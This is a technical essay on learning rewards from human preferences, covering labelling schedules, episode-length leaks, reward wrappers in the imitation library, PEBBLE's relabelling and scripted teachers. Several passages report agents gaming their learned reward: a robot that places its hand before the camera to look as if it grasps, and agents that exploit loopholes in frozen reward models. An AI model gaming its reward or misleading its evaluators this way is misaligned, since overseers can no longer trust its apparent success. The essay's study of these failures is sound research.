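The agent has to wait for the teacher only at the start. In the rl-teacher example, the agent first acts at random to produce clips, and then the program pauses until the teacher has labelled 175 pairs. The program trains the reward model on these labels, then requests another every few seconds while the agent keeps learning. In the 2017 experiments, a quarter of the robotics labels and 500 of the labels for each Atari game compared clips from an untrained policy. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on these first labels before the policy began to learn, because a policy that learns from an untrained model may get permanently stuck in bad behaviour.

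After this start, the labelling rate declines. On the robotics tasks, after T frames of training, it is proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The labeling rate falls to half its starting value after two million frames and to a quarter after six million. The reward model needs many labels early so that it doesn't mislead the policy from the start, but it also needs some later because a better policy reaches situations that nobody has judged yet. On Atari, fitting used only the latest 3,000 labels so that older labels would not outweigh the newest ones.

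People could only approximate such a schedule, which a script can follow exactly. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet, and those labelling Atari could start up to half an hour early or late. The server sometimes ran out of clips to show them. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of one Hopper run to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also list uneven labelling among the possible reasons why human labels did worse than scripted ones on Atari. If somebody labels two hundred pairs in one burst, all the clips show the policy's behaviour at about that time, so the reward model learns little about behaviour at other points in training.

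The strongest evidence that timing matters is an experiment in which the script gave all its labels at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and few won. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. The script made no labelling errors, so human mistakes can't explain the rallies. A reward model frozen after the first labels satisfies the assumption that reward follows a fixed rule, but keeping the rule fixed caused this failure.

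The labels also depend on the learner because the clips come from the policy's own behaviour. The reward model is most reliable for behaviour like the agent's recent play, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and later labels have to cover the new behaviour.

Clip length also affects the supply of labels. On the robotics tasks, the reward model learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from the same number of comparisons of clips. A longer clip contains more information but takes longer to judge. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length, which was between one and two seconds.

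### What the interface gave away

An agent that ignores the environment's reward can still get information about the task from step(), which also returns an observation and indicates whether the episode has ended. Gym's Hopper ends the episode when the robot falls over. If an agent receives a small positive reward on every step, it will learn from this alone to stay upright, regardless of the teacher's preferences.

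Christiano and colleagues called variable-length episodes a "subtle source of supervision" and removed them all. On the robotics tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty in the true reward, and the agent could learn about this penalty only through labels. On Atari, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when the game ended. The game still restarted, but the learning algorithm treated play as one continuous episode. The information that dying was bad now had to come from the labels, and the contractors' instructions described a clip in which the player dies as "definitely bad".

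imitation, a Python library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, explains in its documentation how much an ending can reveal. In CartPole the episode ends in failure, so the agent should make it last. In Mountain Car it ends in success, so the agent should finish quickly. A reward model for either task needs to get only one thing right, the sign of the reward. An algorithm that happens to favour positive rewards will look good on CartPole even if it has learned nothing from people. The documentation cites an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL, an algorithm that imitates expert demonstrations, reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

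The Atari observations had a more obvious leak because the games display the score on screen, and an image-based reward model could learn to use it. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

In other cases the reward function used information that the teacher couldn't see. Gym's robotics rewards subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that the robot's motors apply at its joints. These forces aren't visible on video, so a person's labels can hardly teach the agent to reduce them. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty from the true reward. This made the comparison fairer, but it also limited their results to the parts of the task visible on video. Anyone who wants to protect a real robot's motors would have to add such a penalty by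 hand.

OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The labels had reached the reward model unaltered, but the agent's behaviour had misled the person who gave them.

### Why it matters how episodes end

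Variable-length episodes cause a second problem, which would remain even if they revealed nothing about the task. As the earlier CartPole example showed, comparisons of equal-length clips leave the zero point of the learned reward open. Adding a constant c to the reward of every transition raises the total of a clip of k transitions by kc, which cancels when the teacher compares clips A and B:

(r̂(A) + kc) − (r̂(B) + kc) = r̂(A) − r̂(B)

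The agent, however, adds up rewards over whole episodes, which can differ in length. If an episode has T transitions and an original total of G, the new total is

G + cT

When every episode has the same length T, all totals change by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. When the agent's choices affect T, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid in which the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1 per step. Every three-step clip that ends before the goal totals −3 before the change and +3 after it, so the predicted probability for any pair of these clips is 0.5 both times. Whole episodes differ in length, however, so the change adds more to the totals of longer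 ones. The table compares a short route, a long route and an agent that wanders until a time limit of 100 steps.

| Reward and episode | Goal after 5 steps | Goal after 20 steps | Goal never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, episode ends at the goal | −5 | −20 | −100 |
| +1 per step, episode ends at the goal | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 added to every step, episode always lasts 100 steps | 195 | 180 | 100 |

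The agent does best to take the short route when the reward is −1 per step, and to stay away from the goal when it is +1. The best behavior changes once c exceeds 1, because each extra step then increases the total reward instead of reducing it.

In the last row, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. Each step of waiting there was worth 0 before the change and 2 after it. The short route therefore earns 5 × 1 + 95 × 2 = 195, and the three outcomes rank in the same order as in the first row. Knox and Stone had used a similar remedy for TAMER's positive circuits by making the task continue after the goal.

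A fixed episode length also makes the labels more informative. Some clips will now show the agent waiting at the goal, and a teacher can compare them with clips in which it is still walking. Under the original rewards, three steps of waiting total 0 and three steps of walking total −3, so the model should give a probability of about 0.95 that the teacher prefers the waiting clip. The reward model can learn from such pairs how much better it is to be at the goal than to be still walking.

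Christiano and colleagues fixed the length of episodes to stop the leak and don't mention this second benefit. They knew that the labels don't determine the reward's zero point, and they shifted the learned reward to an average of zero. This shift is harmless as long as episodes never end early. If the agent could end an episode early, it would gain by doing so whenever it expected below-average rewards from then on, and the labels give no reason to set that threshold at the average. Knox and colleagues also criticise several later papers for setting the zero point through such technical choices without discussing what those choices imply about the task.

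An experiment by Knox and colleagues shows how much the wrong zero point can harm the learned policy. People compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted at least 1 point unless the vehicle passed a coin, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. A reward model fitted to 1,437 labels in the usual way produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1. The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended sooner than the other, and padded the shorter clip with dummy steps whose reward was fixed at 0. With the extra pairs, about 180 labels were enough for a nearly optimal policy. They call the remedy imperfect because it assumes that the time after an episode has no value to the teacher. The teacher may value that time if finishing early frees the vehicle for another delivery.

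Knox and colleagues also propose that people compare clips by regret instead of total reward. Regret measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second. Regret is the sum of the advantages of the clip's actions, with the sign reversed. The advantage is the same quantity that COACH uses, but computed for an optimal policy instead of the agent's current one. A constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regret, so in principle the labels can rule it out. On the delivery labels, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.573 against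 0.620, where guessing gives 0.693. Regret is harder to compute, because the program has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each reward function it considers while fitting.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they "actually witness in the clip". A contractor who followed this instruction strictly would judge clips as the total-reward model assumes, and so would have to prefer the car that was about to crash.

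### Variable-length episodes in later libraries

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if episodes vary in length while it is training a reward model from preferences. It applies the same check to two algorithms that learn a reward from demonstrations, but not to methods that copy an expert's actions one transition at a time, because these never use episode length. *imitation* (2022), the paper that describes the library, also advises against evaluating on environments with variable-length episodes, which had confounded earlier results.

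Users can turn the check off by setting allow_variable_horizon=True, but the maintainers do not officially support this. They list only a few acceptable uses. One is a task in which the episode's ending reveals little compared with what the agent has to learn. For example, a robot might have to solve a Rubik's cube, with the episode ending if the robot falls over. Even then, the maintainers ask researchers to disclose that the ending reveals some information.

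A sister project, seals, supplies wrappers that convert existing environments. One hides the end of an episode and restarts the environment immediately, much as Christiano and colleagues did on Atari. Another continues the episode after the end, returning the same observation at every step regardless of the agent's actions. The reward for these steps is 0 unless the user sets another value. They resemble the dummy steps of Knox and colleagues, although a reward model that doesn't use the environment's reward will output its own value for them. A third wrapper blacks out chosen parts of the screen, such as the score.

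Gymnasium lets the user choose whether a fall or a lost life ends an episode. By default, its current Hopper ends the episode when the robot becomes "unhealthy", which includes falling over. According to Gymnasium's documentation, setting terminate_when_unhealthy=False in earlier versions makes every episode run to its limit of 1,000 steps, and the current version keeps that setting. For Atari, an option listed in Gymnasium's *Misc Wrappers* makes step() return terminated=True whenever the player loses a life. This can help an agent that learns from the game's score, but in a preference experiment it would restore a signal that Christiano and colleagues had removed.

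## The imitation library: a reward model placed in a wrapper

In Christiano and colleagues' system, the training code computed the learned reward and discarded the one from step(). Ready-made learning algorithms learn from whatever reward step() returns, and changing that would mean rewriting each one. The imitation library leaves the algorithm as it is and puts the environment in a wrapper that contains the reward model, so step() returns the learned reward in place of the environment's own.

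Such a wrapper can supply rewards learned from demonstrations as well as from human preferences. Of the seven algorithms that *imitation* describes, one learns a reward from preference comparisons and three use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In all four, a policy must then be able to train on the learned reward.

### What RewardWrapper leaves out

Gymnasium has a class for changing rewards, called RewardWrapper. A programmer extends it by writing one method, reward(), which takes the old reward and returns a new one. In an example from Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, every CartPole reward r becomes 2r + 1, so a step earns 3 instead of 1. Other reward wrappers clip or rescale the reward.

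A reward model doesn't fit into RewardWrapper's reward() method, which receives only the environment's old reward. In CartPole that reward is 1 on every step, so the method would receive the same input whether the pole was upright or falling. In the Gymnasium source code, the wrapper's step() method has both the action and the new observation, but it passes only the old reward to reward(). VectorRewardWrapper, the version for many environments at once, has the same limit.

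A programmer who wants a learned reward therefore has to start from the more general Wrapper class and override step() itself. For a single environment, that could look like this:

```python
class LearnedReward(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, reward_model):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.reward_model = reward_model

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        self.last_obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
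        return self.last_obs, info

    def step(self, action):
        obs, old, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        done = terminated or truncated
        new = self.reward_model(self.last_obs, action, obs, done)
        info["original_env_rew"] = old
        self.last_obs = obs
        return obs, new, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper has to store the last observation because step() returns only the new one, while the reward model scores the whole transition.

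### One step through RewardVecEnvWrapper

The corresponding class in imitation is RewardVecEnvWrapper. It encloses a vector environment, which runs several copies of an environment side by side and advances them all in one call. The vector environments come from Stable-Baselines3, a library of standard reinforcement learning algorithms. One line puts the reward model in place:

```python
venv = RewardVecEnvWrapper(venv, reward_net.predict_processed)
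```

When it is constructed, the wrapper resets all the copies of the environment and stores their first observations. When the algorithm sends a batch of actions, the wrapper forwards them to the copies and waits for the results. It then calls the reward model on four arrays: the stored observations, the actions, the new observations and the done flags. (Stable-Baselines3 still uses a single flag for the end of an episode, as early Gym did.) The wrapper replaces the original rewards with the model's outputs and saves the originals in the info dictionary under the key original_env_rew.

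The documentation is inconsistent about the fourth array. In the wrapper's description, it is a vector of episode timesteps, but in imitation's definition of a reward function and in the network's signature, it contains done flags. A programmer who followed the wrapper's description would write a reward function that expects step numbers but receives true or false values.

For example, take one copy of CartPole and consider only the pole's angle. Suppose the reward model has learned to give a reward of 1 minus one twentieth of the angle, in degrees, after the action. CartPole ends the episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees.

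| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored observation | 9° | 11° |
| Angle after the action | 11° | 13° |
| Done | no | yes |
| Environment's reward, kept in info | 1 | 1 |
| Learned reward, returned by step() | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Observation returned by step() | 11° | 1° |

The environment's reward is the same for both steps, but the learned reward drops from 0.45 to 0.35 as the pole falls. The algorithm receives the learned reward and needs no changes to learn from it.

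### Automatic resets

In the second step, the pole ended at 13° but step() returned an observation of 1°. A vector environment can't stop all its copies whenever one finishes, so it resets each copy separately. Stable-Baselines3 does this within the same step() call, so it returns the first observation of the next episode and puts the real last observation in info under the key terminal_observation.

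If a wrapper used the returned observation, the reward model would score a move from 11° to 1°. The model would return 0.95, making the fall the highest-reward step of the episode. To avoid this, the wrapper has to compute the reward using the 13° from info, then store the 1° for the next step.

Gymnasium's own vector environments behave differently by default. According to the current Gymnasium source, they return the 13° observation as usual, and the next call ignores the action for that copy, resets it and returns the 1° observation with a reward of zero. A wrapper that doesn't account for this reset would give the 0.95 reward one call later, for a jump from 13° to 1° that no action caused. Gymnasium's built-in reward wrappers leave the zero on this call unchanged, but anyone who overrides step() has to add that exception themselves.

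Gymnasium also offers a mode that resets within the same call, and one in which the user resets finished copies. Towers (2025) explains in *Deep Dive* that one mode can't be converted into another because they differ in the number of calls per episode, so training code must be written for a specific mode. The key for the last observation is now "final_obs", but was "final_observation" before version 1.0. According to PyTorch's documentation, versions of Gym before 0.22 did not return the last observation at all, so a wrapper had no correct final observation to give the reward model. Gymnasium's *Wrappers* lists some wrappers that stop with an error if the mode doesn't suit them, but a home-made wrapper has no such check unless its author writes one.

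Resets can also spoil a reward model's training data. In the seals library, the wrapper that hides episode endings originally replaced the final observation of each episode with the first observation of the next. According to a pull request on GitHub, this visible jump may leak information to a reward model, especially in games such as CoinRun, where the reward usually comes at the end. The new version adds a separate transition for the switch, so the episode's last action keeps its real outcome.

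### The order of the wrappers

Programs often put several wrappers around one environment, and each wrapper receives only what the one inside it returns. During preference learning, imitation uses a second wrapper, BufferingWrapper, to record the agent's play. According to a comment in the source code for *preference comparisons*, BufferingWrapper must be applied before the wrapper that changes the reward, so that it records the environment's original rewards.

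The wrapper order matters most when a script labels the clips by their recorded reward. If the recorder were outside the reward wrapper, the script would compare clips by the reward model's own output. Suppose the untrained model gave one clip a total reward of 2 and another a total of 1. The script would label the first clip as better, the model would train on that label, and the gap would grow. The model would appear to fit the labels very well, although they contained no information about the task.

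Wrapping a BufferingWrapper in a new RewardVecEnvWrapper in the middle of a run may also raise an error. RewardVecEnvWrapper resets everything inside it on creation, and BufferingWrapper by default raises an error if it is reset while it still holds uncollected recordings.

Other mistakes produce no error. If the wrapper that blacks out an Atari game's score is outside the reward wrapper, the policy gets the masked image but the reward model still receives the image with the score visible. The library misses this because it only checks that the reward model and the environment declare the same observation and action spaces, and a masked image has the same size and range of values as an unmasked one. A wrapper that clips rewards, by contrast, does nothing if it is inside the reward wrapper, because the reward model's output replaces the clipped reward.

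The info dictionary can also leak reward information. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, a blog post, points out that some robotics environments record there whether the robot reached its goal, and that a biased reward function could exploit this. RewardVecEnvWrapper adds the original reward to the dictionary. This is normally harmless because a standard policy doesn't take info as an input, but a custom policy or reward function that reads the whole dictionary would have access to the original reward and any record of success.

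### Normalising a reward that is still changing

As a reward model fits its labels more closely, the Bradley–Terry loss often pushes the total rewards of good and bad clips further apart. The same behaviour can then earn a reward of a very different size, which makes the policy harder to train. To keep the scale steady, imitation's NormalizedRewardNet class subtracts the running mean of the model's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Only the policy receives these normalized rewards, and the reward model trains on its raw outputs.

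The running statistics can also change the reward for a transition, even when the reward model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the model gives a transition a raw reward of 3 while the running mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The policy receives (3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2. Later, the agent has improved and most of its transitions score about 3, so the running mean has risen to 3. The policy now receives 0 for the same transition.

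The imitation library's *Reward Networks* explains that, by default, the statistics update on every call to predict_processed, the method that supplies rewards to the policy. Scoring test episodes with this method therefore changes the rewards for later training, unless the programmer passes update_stats=False. The library's load_reward function, which loads a saved reward model, keeps the statistics frozen by default.

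Gymnasium's NormalizeReward and Stable-Baselines3's VecNormalize divide the reward by an estimate of the spread of returns and do not subtract a mean. Dividing by any fixed positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting a mean moves the zero point, so it can change the best policy unless all episodes have the same length. Gymnasium's documentation warns, however, that the scaling will be wrong just after the wrapper is created or the policy changes, because it depends on past trajectories.

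### Which reward the log shows

When a wrapper replaces the reward, the "mean reward" in a training log is calculated from the environment's reward if the recorder is inside the wrapper, and from the learned reward if it is outside. RewardVecEnvWrapper also offers a callback that logs the mean learned reward over recent episodes (100 by default).

People have confused such numbers even without a reward model. In a 2020 issue about Stable-Baselines3, reposted by Lightrun, a user found that the training and evaluation logs showed different rewards per time step on an Atari game. One log recorded the reward before preprocessing clipped it, and the other recorded it afterwards. The logs also showed different episode lengths, because the preprocessing ended an episode whenever the player lost a life.

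The confusion does more harm with a learned reward, because that reward can rise while the agent gets no better at the task, as with the Mountain Car agents that Knox and Stone trained at γ = 1. Normalising by subtracting a running mean can also hide progress, because it keeps the average reward near zero however well the agent does.

The official example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* avoids this. It trains the agent through the reward wrapper, then evaluates the policy for ten episodes on the original environment, which still returns the true reward. For a task without a true reward, such as Hopper's backflip, a person has to evaluate the policy by watching the agent.

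### Frozen and changing weights

If a programmer avoids all these traps, the wrapped environment returns one number per transition, on time, through an unmodified step(). It is tempting to conclude that the conflict between human feedback and the interface has gone away. For a finished reward model, this is correct. Write w for the weights of the model, including any running statistics, and r̂ for its output. If each state s produces one observation O(s), the wrapped environment has the reward function

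R(s, a, s′) = r̂(O(s), a, O(s′), done; w)

As long as w is fixed, this is a rule like any other, and the wrapped environment is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. Its state has to include the clock if a time limit can end an episode, and the last observation if observations are noisy. A learning algorithm doesn't have to treat this environment specially, even if the rule poorly describes what the teacher wanted.

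During preference learning, each round of fitting updates w using the labels so far, so the reward for a transition now depends on the history of training as well as on s, a and s′. The change is especially abrupt in the open-source wrapper HumanPreferencesEnvWrapper. By default, it switches to the predicted reward after the reward model has had ten training steps, so the rule for the reward changes between one call to step() and the next.

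Mathematically, the reward becomes a fixed function again if w is counted as part of the state, which is then (s, w). But the observation doesn't include w, and how w changes depends on the teacher, the fitting procedure and the agent's own behaviour. An action could therefore increase later rewards by influencing later labels. Standard algorithms don't account for any of this and optimise as if the current reward rule were permanent.

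Programmers sometimes change an environment during training. Stable-Baselines3's *Vectorized Environments* gives an example in which a robot walks on different terrains and a callback changes the friction of the ground. An agent on slippery ground may detect the slipping from its own movements. But a change in a reward model's weights alters only the environment's reward. A standard policy doesn't take the reward as an input, so it can adapt only through further training.

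### What the changes cost, and why training often works anyway

imitation's examples train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn from experience that the current policy has just gathered, and then throw it away. Like other actor-critic methods, PPO also learns an estimate of V(s), and this estimate is what suffers when the reward model changes.

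Suppose every step earns 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.97, as in one of the examples. V is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.97), or about 16.7, in every state. In its simplest form, the algorithm estimates the advantage of an action as

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is 0.5 + 0.97 × 16.7 − 16.7, or about 0. Now the reward model changes and every step earns 0.8. Until V catches up, the estimate is 0.3 for every action, as if they had all become better than usual. This does little damage. When all actions in a state get the same score, the pushes on their probabilities cancel on average, and the error only adds noise.

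An uneven change in state values can mislead the policy. Suppose one action leads to a state whose value rises from 10 to 20 under the new weights, and another leads to a state whose value stays at 12. If both actions earn the same immediate reward, the old V favours the second, so the policy moves in the wrong direction until V has learned the new values. PPO's usual estimate reduces this error by including actual rewards from many later steps, which already reflect the new weights.

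Several features of PPO limit the damage further. In the example, it gathers about 2,048 transitions, learns from them and discards them. If the reward model changes only between batches, the rewards within a batch are consistent, apart from any drift in the running statistics. The clip range setting, 0.1 in the newer example, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 10% in one batch, so one misleading batch usually can't move the policy far. V also trains on every batch, so it can keep up with the reward model if the model changes slowly enough.

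Freezing the reward model's weights early would avoid these problems, but Christiano and colleagues' scripted Pong experiment shows how badly that can turn out. The newer *Preference Comparisons* example in imitation also supports continued updates. It runs five iterations, but a code comment recommends 60 for better performance, even though each iteration normally changes the reward model again. The comment is not experimental evidence, and more iterations may help for other reasons, such as more training, but it suggests that the extra rounds help PPO more than the changing rewards hurt it. Changing rewards are a bigger problem for algorithms with a replay buffer, because they keep learning from outdated rewards.

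## PEBBLE: stored rewards that go out of date

Algorithms that learn from a replay buffer are off-policy, because much of their experience comes from earlier versions of the policy. They reuse each stored transition many times, and the transition normally includes the reward that step() returned at the time. If that reward came from a reward model, it is out of date as soon as the model changes.

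In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) keep stored rewards up to date by recalculating every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. They call this relabelling.

### One transition, two rewards

PEBBLE trains its policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that learns an estimate of Q(s, a). For each transition it draws from the buffer, SAC moves Q(s, a) towards the target

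r + γV(s′)

where r is the stored reward and V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. (SAC also adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which we can ignore here.)

Suppose a robot arm pushes a door handle. An early reward model, trained on few labels, gives this transition a reward of 0.2, and a later one gives it 0.9. Waiting in the same state earns 0.5 under both models. Let V(s′) be 10 throughout and γ be 0.99, as in PEBBLE.

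| Action | Stored reward | Target | Current reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the handle | 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 10.4 |

SAC learns from the stored rewards that waiting is better, although the current reward model gives pushing a higher reward. New experience of pushing would correct this, but the policy has learned to push less often.

The error grows when it affects many steps. If every step earned 0.2, Q would settle at 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20, and if every step earned 0.9, it would settle at 90. Relabelling corrects r at once, but the value estimate V still reflects the old rewards. The first target after relabelling is therefore only 0.9 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.7. Each round of updates closes at most 1% of the remaining gap to 90, so closing half of it takes about 69 rounds.

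### Exploring, asking and relabelling

In PEBBLE, the agent first explores for 10,000 time steps without a teacher, because a policy that acts at random produces clips that are hard to judge. During this phase, the reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour in the buffer, so unfamiliar states earn more.

The teacher then compares clips in sessions. On the Walker task, with a budget of 1,400 labels, the teacher compares 140 pairs of 50-step clips every 20,000 time steps. To select them, the program draws a large batch of pairs and keeps those where the predicted probability of either choice is closest to 0.5. Choosing these uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random on Quadruped, a task with a four-legged robot, but made no difference on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks.

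After exploration, and with resets left out, the loop looks roughly like this:

```python
while training:
    if time_for_session():
        labels += teacher.compare(uncertain_pairs(buffer))
        reward_model.fit(labels)
        buffer.rewards = reward_model(buffer.obs, buffer.actions)
    action = policy.sample(obs)
    next_obs, _, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    buffer.add(obs, action, reward_model(obs, action), next_obs)
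    policy.learn(buffer.sample())
    obs = next_obs
```

The line that assigns buffer.rewards relabels the stored transitions. It needs only their observations and actions, so the program doesn't have to call step() again. The exploration transitions entered the buffer with novelty rewards, which are unrelated to the task. The first relabelling replaces these with learned rewards, which makes the exploration data useful for the task. An on-policy algorithm would have discarded those transitions.

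With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. A version of Christiano and colleagues' system that used PPO could not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, but with many more labels, from 2,500 to 50,000 for the hardest tasks.

These comparisons can't show how much relabelling contributed, because PEBBLE also differed from the competing method in its exploration phase and its choice of pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to measure what each adds. On Quadruped, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration before the first labels improved it further. They published these results as learning curves without final scores, and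 only for this task, so the size of the gain on other tasks is uncertain.

The researchers also acted as teachers themselves, spending at most an hour per task. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiments, which used a different simulation.

### Storing no reward at all

Three years before PEBBLE, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) avoided outdated rewards in another way. It combined a reward model with a version of DQN, an off-policy algorithm that also learns Q. The buffer stored the observation, action, discount factor and next observation, but no reward. Each time the algorithm drew a batch, the program computed the rewards with the current reward model.

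This mattered especially for the demonstrations, recordings of an expert player that stayed in the buffer permanently. The first round of training on them took place before the reward model had been trained on any labels, when its outputs were small random numbers. If the buffer had stored those numbers, they would have stayed there for the whole run. Rewards stored with the agent's own experience would also have gone out of date. The buffer held the agent's last million steps, and the reward model changed every 100,000 steps, so a transition could stay in the buffer while the model changed ten times.

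The priorities in the buffer could still be out of date. The program drew transitions more often if their Q estimates had been far from the target, and it updated a transition's priority only when it added or drew that transition. A change in the reward model could therefore make a transition important again without raising its priority.

The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies the computation needed for relabelling as the main limitation of PEBBLE's approach. However, computing rewards for each batch as it is drawn doesn't necessarily take less computation. Ibarz and colleagues drew 32 transitions every four steps, which required 800,000 reward calculations per version of the model, while relabelling their full buffer once would have required about a million. PEBBLE draws 1,024 transitions at a time on Walker, so at one update per step this method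 would require about 20 million calculations between sessions, far more than relabelling even a million stored transitions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless builds on PEBBLE and computes rewards when each batch is drawn.

Ibarz and colleagues froze the final reward models from their most successful runs and trained a new agent from scratch on each. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had changed during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse because they found loopholes in the reward model, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. When labels keep arriving, the teacher can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common. This result is stronger evidence against freezing than the 2017 Pong experiment,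 in which the frozen model had learned only from early labels.

DQN scored higher than the 2017 on-policy system on Enduro but lower on BeamRider. With 3,400 labels and no demonstrations, DQN scored 1,400 on Enduro, compared with 0 for the earlier system with 3,300 labels. On BeamRider, DQN scored 4,000 and the earlier system scored 10,000 with the same label counts.

### compute_reward: a reward calculated outside step()

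Goal-based robotics tasks offer a precedent for recalculating rewards. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* introduced a set of these tasks for Gym, in which the reward is −1 until the robot reaches its goal and 0 once it has. An untrained agent may never reach the goal and so receive only −1.

Hindsight experience replay, an off-policy technique, makes use of these failures. Suppose a gripper should move to a target but stops 10 centimetres to the left of it. The algorithm adds a copy of the attempt to its training data with the goal changed to where the gripper stopped. Under the new goal the attempt succeeded, so its final reward must change from −1 to 0.

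Gymnasium-Robotics, a companion library to Gymnasium, supports this with a method called compute_reward, which the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* documents:

```python
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
new_goal = obs["achieved_goal"]
new_reward = env.compute_reward(new_goal, new_goal, info)
```

The first argument is the goal the robot achieved, and the second is the goal it should have achieved. Given the original goal, the method must return the same reward as step(). Other methods recalculate "terminated" and "truncated", since a new goal may also change when the episode ends.

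So an official extension of the interface already lets training code calculate a reward long after the transition. Hindsight experience replay uses it to apply the same reward rule to a different goal, whereas PEBBLE's relabelling replaces the rule with a better estimate and leaves the goal unchanged. The arguments of compute_reward don't include the action or the full observation, so if a reward model needed them, they would have to be passed in "info". The result of compute_reward must also match the reward from step(), and with a learned model this would hold only until the model's next update.

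Many environments have no method for computing rewards retrospectively. Scilab-RL's *Add environment to MakeDictObs wrapper* explains that Meta-World, for example, lacks one, so Scilab-RL adds it in a wrapper.

Changing goals in hindsight can also lower performance. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that weight several objectives and relabel past experience with different weights. The relabeling lowered performance by 2.87 standard deviations on the swimmer robot and 4.03 on the half-cheetah. The result doesn't apply directly to PEBBLE, which has no such weights to change.

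### Scripted teachers

Most of the PEBBLE experiments used a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. People are less reliable, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six scripted teachers, five of which imitate human habits.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
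| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The Myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between that reward and the end of the clip. A reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value, and the first reward in a 50-step clip counts for about 0.6%.

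The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold equal to 10% of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves. If the agent earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip averages 25 points and the threshold is 2.5. Even these scripted teachers therefore depend on the learner, contrary to the fourth assumption.

PEBBLE did better than the PPO version of the 2017 system on most of the four tasks. Both learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can give wrong answers. On Quadruped, ties and skipped questions were more useful than perfect labels. Lee and colleagues also tried the 2017 precaution of assuming that 10% of answers are random, but it helped only marginally in a test on Walker with the Mistake teacher.

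All six teachers calculate their answers from the environment's own reward. The training code discards the reward from step(), but the script uses it to produce the "human" labels, and the researchers use it again to score the policy. The experiment therefore measures how well a system can recover an existing reward function, whereas preference learning is meant for tasks that don't have one. The Stoc teacher also follows the same formula that the reward model assumes.

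A scripted teacher also can't correct flaws in the reward function it uses to choose labels. In PEBBLE's experiments, Walker earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. The Oracle's labels would not have corrected this, but a person used 200 labels to teach the robot to walk on both legs.

People's aims differed from the score in the Atari experiments too. In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Ibarz and colleagues also found that people mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, which did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. A script that mislabels pairs at the same rate would reproduce the mistakes but not the difference in aims.

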